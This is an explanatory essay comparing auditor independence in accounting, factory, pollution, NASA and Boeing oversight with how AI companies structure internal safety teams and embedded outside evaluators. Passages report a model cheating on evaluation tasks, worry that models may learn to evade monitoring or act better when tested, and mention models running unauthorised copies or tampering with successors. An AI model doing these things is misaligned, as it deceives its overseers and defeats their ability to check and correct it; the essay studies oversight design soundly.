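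Guan and colleagues also found that the connected auditors earned higher fees, which they saw as a sign of favours going both ways. If so, it would be hard to tell how much of the leniency came from the personal tie and how much from the money.

Wang, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Do alumni relationships between executive directors and auditors matter for financial reporting quality?*, studied listed companies in China from 2009 to 2019. They also found more earnings manipulation where the auditor and an executive director had attended the same university. They think these auditors trust their clients more and challenge them less.

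The effect of a social tie may depend on whom the auditor knows. *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, by He, Pittman and colleagues, examines ties with the directors who oversee the audit. A friend on that committee could pass on information and support the auditor against managers who want an error left alone, or could make everyone less vigilant. Donghui Wu, who worked on this study and the one about executives, takes the overall view in CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* that trust from social ties makes it easier for auditors and executives to collude. He was describing a country with weak law enforcement and an economy that relies heavily on *guanxi*, or personal connections, so the harm may be smaller elsewhere.

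Factory audits offer evidence from many more countries. Clothing brands and other companies that buy from factories abroad often send private auditors to check for child labour, locked fire exits and other breaches of their codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, or when the factory paid for the audit instead of the buyer. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer.

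Teams reported more violations when they were more experienced and fewer when they knew the factory. People usually gain both skill and familiarity during a long assignment, but an organisation can get the skill without the familiarity by sending experienced people to places they don't know.

Returning auditors may grow fond of the managers. Short and colleagues also suggest that people tend to look where they looked last time, while a newcomer looks somewhere else. This could happen even to an auditor who dislikes the managers. An AI evaluator who has tested several generations of a company's models may similarly keep running the tests that found problems in the first generation.

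Some of the drop could also be genuine. A factory may have fixed what the auditor found on the first visit, or a returning auditor may know which breaches are too trivial to write down. A count of reported violations can't show how many the auditor missed.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the research on US banks, which took more risks after their supervisors moved further away. An overseer can be nearby without being familiar, because a nearby office can send an examiner who has never visited the bank. The bank studies also measured how the banks behaved, while the factory study measured what auditors wrote down.

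### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Learning how far auditors' reports depart from the truth requires measuring the truth separately. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where they also changed how some of the auditors got their work and their pay (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

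Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimneys, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strong: auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

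The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, stayed with the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
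3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some plants under the usual system, where auditors weren't expecting it. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the table gives the share of plants with readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

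| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The engineers found that 59% of plants audited under the usual system exceeded the limit, while auditors had reported only 7%. Innocent explanations therefore don't account for the cluster of auditors' readings just under the limit. If plants were cleaning up only as much as the law demanded, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors were writing down a compliant reading without measuring anything.

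Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings typically vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from cleaner water and from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group strongly influenced the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

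The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% received a closure warning or lost their power supply in fewer than 10% of cases, while those at more than ten times the limit did in more than 70%. Honest reports led to cleaner plants mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

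### How much of the improvement came from payment

The experiment can't show what changing payment alone would have achieved, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. It helps to separate who paid the auditors, how much they earned and what they earned it for.

Nobody knows how much difference it made to pay auditors from a central fund instead of having the plant pay them. Without random assignment, central payment might have done little, because plants could have kept choosing lenient auditors. In the factory audits, teams reported fewer violations when the factory paid, which suggests that the source of the money matters. But factories that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways that also affect the number of violations reported.

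The higher fee is unlikely to have worked without the other changes. It brought auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. An auditor who kept inventing numbers would usually have made more profit, as long as nobody checked. Some audit firms also worked under both systems, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the old one. If extra income had simply made these firms more honest, their reports would have improved at both groups of plants.

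The evidence for rewarding accuracy is better. When these rewards began at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. The timing is consistent with the rewards causing the jump, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at once, so there was no randomly chosen group without rewards for comparison. The number of audit firms working under the reformed system also rose from 18 to 27 that year, and the new firms may have behaved differently.

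Most of the misreporting that the reforms corrected was probably deliberate, since auditors had reported readings for samples they never took. That may be why rewards for accuracy seemed to help in Gujarat but did so little for the agents valuing a company. Valuing a company leaves much more room for interpretation than measuring a chimney's emissions.

When AI overseers check whether a model broke into a test network, the task is fairly close to measuring pollution from a chimney. A second team could repeat a random sample of such tests if the company gave it the same model. Repeating a test can't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a judgement more like valuing a company. Outsiders could also look for clusters of scores just below any threshold that would trigger costly safeguards, though there may be too few models to show a pattern.

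Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence who audited which plant. India's environment ministry issued national audit rules on 29 August 2025, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they also provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' article *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in how the rules divide authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

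### Whether reputation, liability and professional pride are enough

Many auditors would object that this picture leaves out their reasons for doing the job well. They belong to a profession with a code of ethics, courts can punish them, and their signature is worthless if nobody believes it. The accounting researcher Mark Nelson replied to Moore and colleagues in 2006. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) write that he favoured trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming the system. They argue that waiting was the riskier choice.

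Professional pride seems to have some effect. In the experiment with working auditors, even those on the company's side rejected most of the aggressive accounts. But pride didn't remove the difference between the two groups, and it can fail even where the rules are clear. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein described how partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. The profession's standards plainly banned this, yet few of the partners brought their holdings into line, even though they knew regulators would be looking. This doesn't mean any of their audits were wrong, but people who overlook a clear rule about their own money may not notice a subtler bias.

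Legal liability may be a weak deterrent because a lawsuit may come years later or never, while an unhappy client can leave this year. The firm and its staff may also have different incentives, because losing one client may hurt the partner who manages the account more than it hurts a large firm. In Gujarat, auditors routinely filed false reports even though they could lose their certification for it.

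Penalties might work better if detection were quick and likely. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate at plants under the usual system after engineers had recently checked their work, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Reputation, one of the three restraints, can reward either honesty or leniency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, compared 17 audit firms working under Gujarat's usual system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the engineers found, but some were close to accurate and the worst was far off. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Clients of the more accurate firms also received fewer costly penalties.

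Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to prove to the regulator that they were clean, while dirtier plants were better served by auditors known for leniency. Something similar could happen with AI, since a developer that is confident in its model has reason to invite the strictest evaluator it can find, while one with something to hide has reason to choose a less strict one.

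The firms that worked under both of Gujarat's systems are the hardest test of the objection. Each firm had the same training and the same reputation and certification to lose under both, but its reports still changed with the system.

Gujarat's auditors were mostly small firms in a crowded market with low prices. A large international firm has much more to lose, but the prospect of losing everything didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. The firm had an internal team, the Professional Standards Group, whose job was to hold its auditors to the highest standards of accuracy and independence. According to Moore and colleagues, the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account.

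## Safety teams inside AI companies

Arthur Andersen's Professional Standards Group had the expertise to judge the Enron account and gave its advice in time, but the firm's leaders were free to ignore it. Safety teams at AI companies are in much the same position unless the company gives them some power or protection of their own.

### What gives an internal team the power to object

Suppose that a week before launch, a researcher on an AI company's safety team notices that a safety test used an older version of the model. What happens next depends on the researcher's skill and courage, and also on several decisions that managers made long before.

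A safety researcher needs computing power and perhaps a colleague's help to repeat a test. If the head of the product controls the safety team's budget, the researcher has to request these from the person whose launch the results could delay. Pay and promotion also influence researchers, but more slowly. Even if no manager punishes objections, a researcher who helped launch a product can cite it at the next review, while one who prevented an accident usually can't prove it. Staff who own shares in the company may also lose money if a launch is delayed.

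The approval rule also determines whether a researcher's doubt can delay a launch. If the launch needs the safety team's signature, an unsure researcher can hold off signing until someone repeats the test, and the managers have to make the case for going ahead. If the launch proceeds unless the team objects, a researcher with the same evidence has a week to build a case for stopping it, and doubt alone has no effect.

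Finally, the researcher may be able to take the objection to the board. Without that route, directors will probably hear about it from the executive who rejected it, if at all. Even a route that nobody uses may help, because executives who know that a director could ask about an objection have a reason to answer it properly.

### Inside the product team or apart from it

Companies have to decide whether safety staff should sit with the people who build the product. Kaplan and Mikes (2012) argued in *Managing Risks* that the answer depends on how fast the risks change. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft over many years, a separate board of technical experts challenged the project engineers' decisions. Because the risks changed slowly, the board needed to meet only once or twice a year.

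An investment bank can take on a dangerous position in an afternoon, so an annual review would come too late. Kaplan and Mikes recommended that such companies place risk managers inside the business, where they can ask a trader about a deal before it happens. These managers may "go native" and side with the leaders of the business unit, becoming what Management And Accounting Web's summary calls "deal makers rather than deal questioners". Kaplan and Mikes gave the job of preventing this to the senior risk officer and the chief executive. They also described embedded risk managers who reported both to the business and to a central risk department.

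The argument rests on case studies, so it can't show how often embedded staff come to share the outlook of the teams they oversee. The remedy also works less well when the chief executive is the person most eager for the deal, as could easily happen with a major AI release.

A large training run at an AI company takes months, which leaves time for a formal review, but engineers can change a model's safeguards or give it new tools within a day. An embedded researcher could notice a wrong version number during an unrelated conversation, while a separate group would probably see only a finished report that the model had passed.

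*Stepping into the unknown*, a case study of risk management, describes a company that combined independent and embedded risk managers. At an AI company, embedded researchers could gather information while a separate group set their pay and decided whether the evidence supported a release. But engineers might then see the embedded researchers as informers and tell them less.

### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

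About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. They tried three times to get military images of the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

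The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam strike in explaining the accident. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a repair problem. Engineers were used to having to prove that a shuttle was safe, but after this strike they had to prove that it was unsafe, which they could hardly do without pictures.

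NASA's safety staff attended the important meetings but rarely challenged anyone. One safety contractor asked whether the damage analysis was adequate, was told it was, and did not pursue it. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle programme when a colleague raised the possibility of taking pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the "silence of Program-level safety processes undermined oversight".

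The board attributed the silence partly to funding. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but it mostly set policy and gave advice. The safety staff who checked the shuttle still depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding and had little capacity for detailed analysis of their own. The programme's control of the budget may therefore have done as much harm by keeping the safety staff uninformed as by making them reluctant to object.

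CAIB recommended moving several decisions from the shuttle programme to a separate technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and alone could grant exceptions to them. According to the text that Spaceflight Now published, the authority would also verify independently that a shuttle was ready for launch and decide what counted as an "anomalous event". That last power mattered because managers had declined to classify a large loss of foam as an anomaly a few months before Columbia's flight. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

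In its summary, also in Spaceflight Now, the board called for an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA accepted the idea but changed the details. It first gave the power to senior engineers who answered to the agency's chief engineer. In 2006 it moved much of that power to its field centres, outside the programmes' chain of command, with a route for taking disagreements up to the head of NASA.

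In June 2006 O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The mission ended safely.

The person who made the decision in 2006 heard a clear objection from senior safety officials before the launch, which had not happened while Columbia was in orbit. The new structure was only part of the reason, since the accident had also taught everyone at NASA to fear foam. The reform was still limited, because the head of the agency could accept a risk that two of its senior overseers had rejected.

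### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Before the Columbia accident, NASA's safety staff had little authority. Some Boeing employees had authority from the US government but still did not always speak up.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these people itself. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing selected them, and they answered mainly to its managers.

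Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people in total.

In its September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House transportation committee described a 2013 discussion about MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed. The committee also reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test result,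 but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

Boeing had surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Other failures contributed to the crashes. The FAA approved the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS, and its managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Delegation has an advantage, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft much better than most government officials could.

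Congress kept delegation but changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it, and the law forbids Boeing managers to interfere with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's own reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first. The ban on interference is hard to enforce because interference could be as small as a slightly lower pay rise.

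### Strong risk departments and bank losses

Studying only accidents can give a misleading picture of internal overseers. After a disaster, investigators look closely at safety staff who stayed silent, but nobody examines staff who were just as silent on projects that turned out well. Comparing many organisations, including those that avoided disaster, helps to correct for this.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) on the strength and independence of their risk management. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, earned a large salary relative to the chief executive's, or worked with an experienced and active risk committee on the board.

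Companies with higher scores before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower *tail risk* in the next, as measured by how badly a company's shares did on the worst days of the year.

These findings are consistent with strong risk managers preventing losses, but a cautious chief executive might both pay a risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. The chief executive's caution would then explain both the officer's pay and the smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between banks. That comparison can't rule out a change of leadership that both made a bank more cautious and strengthened its risk department.

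Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied reporting lines more directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profitability during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Again, the reporting line may not be the cause, since a board that wants to hear directly from the risk officer probably pays more attention to risk in other ways.

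In both studies, as in the friendly-boards model, the main measure of success was how well shareholders did, so they can't show how strong a safety team must be to protect the public.

### Where AI companies place their safety teams

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after creating it to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that he also accused the company of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products". In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

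The Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, survived but kept changing leaders. OpenAI reassigned its head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and his successor later stepped down as well. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a company spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work. Sharing the work may bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, as Kaplan and Mikes would recommend for risks that change fast, but it may also leave no senior person whose main job is to object.

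OpenAI's arrangements for reviewing releases have become more formal. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI said the committee would have the power to delay a release. The company kept that power when it restructured in October 2025, under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

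An internal Safety Advisory Group sits below the committee. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, this group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or his designee decides. The board can reverse the decision. An employee's objection can therefore stop a release only if the company's leaders accept it or it reaches the directors.

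Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. A co-founder has far more influence than an ordinary safety researcher, but has a large personal stake in the company's success. Under the policy, staff could report violations to the officer and take complaints about the officer to the directors.

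Anthropic has also asked its own staff to criticise its risk reports. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the 2025 sabotage report, and the company published both reviews. Publishing the internal review under the team's name helps protect its members from pressure, because readers can compare it with the outside review.

Written policies are clearer about who makes the final decision than about who sets a reviewer's bonus or approves a request for computing power. Policies for the monitoring teams planned under the White House Accord may have the same gap. Such a team could resemble NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident or the technical authority that came afterwards, depending largely on who funds it and whether it can delay a release.

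### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quoted its 9 October statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quoted another passage, which described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety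 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking information for a press article about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own work.

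Each of them described different circumstances:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and close communication was essential to building trust.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter stated that he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
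- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The two sides disagree about whether contact with METR played a part in the dismissals. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak's account could still be compatible with OpenAI's, since a company could object to how an employee shared information with an evaluator while accepting that the two should talk. Without knowing what Korbak shared and what the rules were at the time, outsiders can't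 tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or the ordinary work of an investigation.

OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding the details, including the privacy of the people involved and the risk of a lawsuit. It also needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, because it could hardly give safety staff wide access otherwise. But the letter mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, and the three wrote that nobody had raised this allegation with them, so if OpenAI relied on it, they never had a chance to respond.

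The researchers feared most for their former colleagues still at OpenAI. They wrote that the dismissals and the way OpenAI handled them were making people afraid to speak. If conduct considered normal a month earlier could now end a career, they wrote, everyone would have to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it encourages critical debate about safety and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

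The fear could be justified even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question knows that a colleague lost his job, believes contact with an evaluator was the reason, and doesn't know about any other misconduct. A cautious employee might therefore say less. Clear rules would help, and would also make it easier for the company to justify dismissing someone who broke them.

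California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It may not protect a researcher who speaks candidly to an evaluator such as METR, because an evaluator is neither an authority nor part of the company.

Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. Instead, the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he argued that the agreements gave less access than Altman had promised in September.

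It is much harder to know whether OpenAI's staff have become more guarded, because an employee who decides not to raise a concern usually leaves no record of it. An anonymous survey like the one Boeing ran in 2016 could give a rough answer if OpenAI conducted one and shared the results with outsiders.

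## Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies

An evaluator employed by another organisation doesn't depend on an AI company's managers for salary or promotion, so they have less to fear from those managers than the company's own safety staff do. But the company still decides whether to let the evaluator in, what to show them and whether to have them back. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated this access with several outside groups, and many of the terms are now public.

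### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether AI models work covertly against their developers, points out that companies use new models internally, often long before release. A model with the wrong goals could do serious damage inside the company, for example by running copies of itself without permission or tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's habits, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much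 earlier in development.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how little an outside test can establish. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had merely learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ruling this out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

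These are good reasons to let an evaluator see training records and monitoring systems, but weaker reasons to have the evaluator work in the company's office, since a contract could in principle provide the records without that. An evaluator who works near engineers is more likely to hear useful chance remarks, but also develops the familiarity that seems to have made factory auditors report fewer violations. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

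Evaluators with good access can still test the wrong thing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warned at a conference in October that someone who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported her view that evaluators also need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

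### Choosing the evaluator and agreeing the terms

The company has the most power at the start, when it chooses who will evaluate it. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) saw this as a concern for evaluators' independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement, starting in early December 2026, in which the nonprofit research lab needs OpenAI's approval for each person it wants to send. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

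Any company with valuable secrets would want such a check. But a company could use it to turn away someone whose earlier reports it disliked, and give a different reason. In Gujarat's reformed audits, plants had to accept whichever auditor the researchers drew at random, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their evaluators themselves.

A company may also have other commercial interests in the evaluator it picks. Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing the inner workings of AI models, is one of the four groups that OpenAI chose in November. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessment, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but it would do less to inform outsiders.

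Payment terms also vary. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported at the time that Anthropic was paying Faculty and that Anthropic itself had said evaluation should not work this way.

Once the company has chosen an evaluator, they negotiate a contract. The company usually has more bargaining power, because an evaluator who rejects its terms gets no access, while the company can approach someone else. The chief executives had reduced this advantage somewhat with public promises. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" days later.

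According to Reuters' sources, both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) dates this to at least 5 October and adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. Firms new to its models need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they know the models better. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

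The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. Theft by outsiders is also a realistic worry. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

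Having company employees watch the evaluators would protect secrets, but it would have a serious drawback. An engineer who might have mentioned a problem to an evaluator over lunch would be less likely to do so with a colleague taking notes.

### Getting access and questioning staff

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a place to work and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the goal is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

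OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read selected safety tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so an unreasonable refusal could embarrass OpenAI.

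Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

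The absence of Slack matters because engineers might mention a problem like the wrong model version to each other without putting it in any report.

OpenAI approves some employees in advance to talk with Apollo's evaluators. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, NPR reported, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

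An engineer who noticed the wrong version but was not on OpenAI's list therefore could not tell Apollo without OpenAI learning of the conversation. An engineer on the list could speak freely, but Apollo would have to confirm the mistake, either by asking OpenAI, which might reveal who had mentioned it, or by finding the mismatch in the records. Checking the records would protect the engineer better, as long as OpenAI had given Apollo the right ones.

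The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023, second-hand claims help little when people demand evidence. But that doesn't justify telling the company about a conversation before the employee has said anything. The rule is also likely to discourage staff more than it would have a few months earlier, because Korbak had already said publicly that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

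OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Both options help an evaluator who already knows whom to ask or what to ask about. During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, by contrast, METR could contact volunteers privately.

### Drafting, redaction, publication and renewal

Evaluators have the most power when drafting their findings, because they write the drafts themselves. The company usually reads the draft before it is published. It can then correct mistakes, as Anthropic's staff and METR did for each other in 2025, but it can also press for milder wording.

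A *redaction right* is a company's contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. A right to approve the whole text is stronger because it also lets the company block conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had this approval right over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it reported making no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

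An evaluator can also list what the company removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. He said none of them had affected the conclusions or tone. Readers could not check that claim, but they knew what kinds of material were missing.

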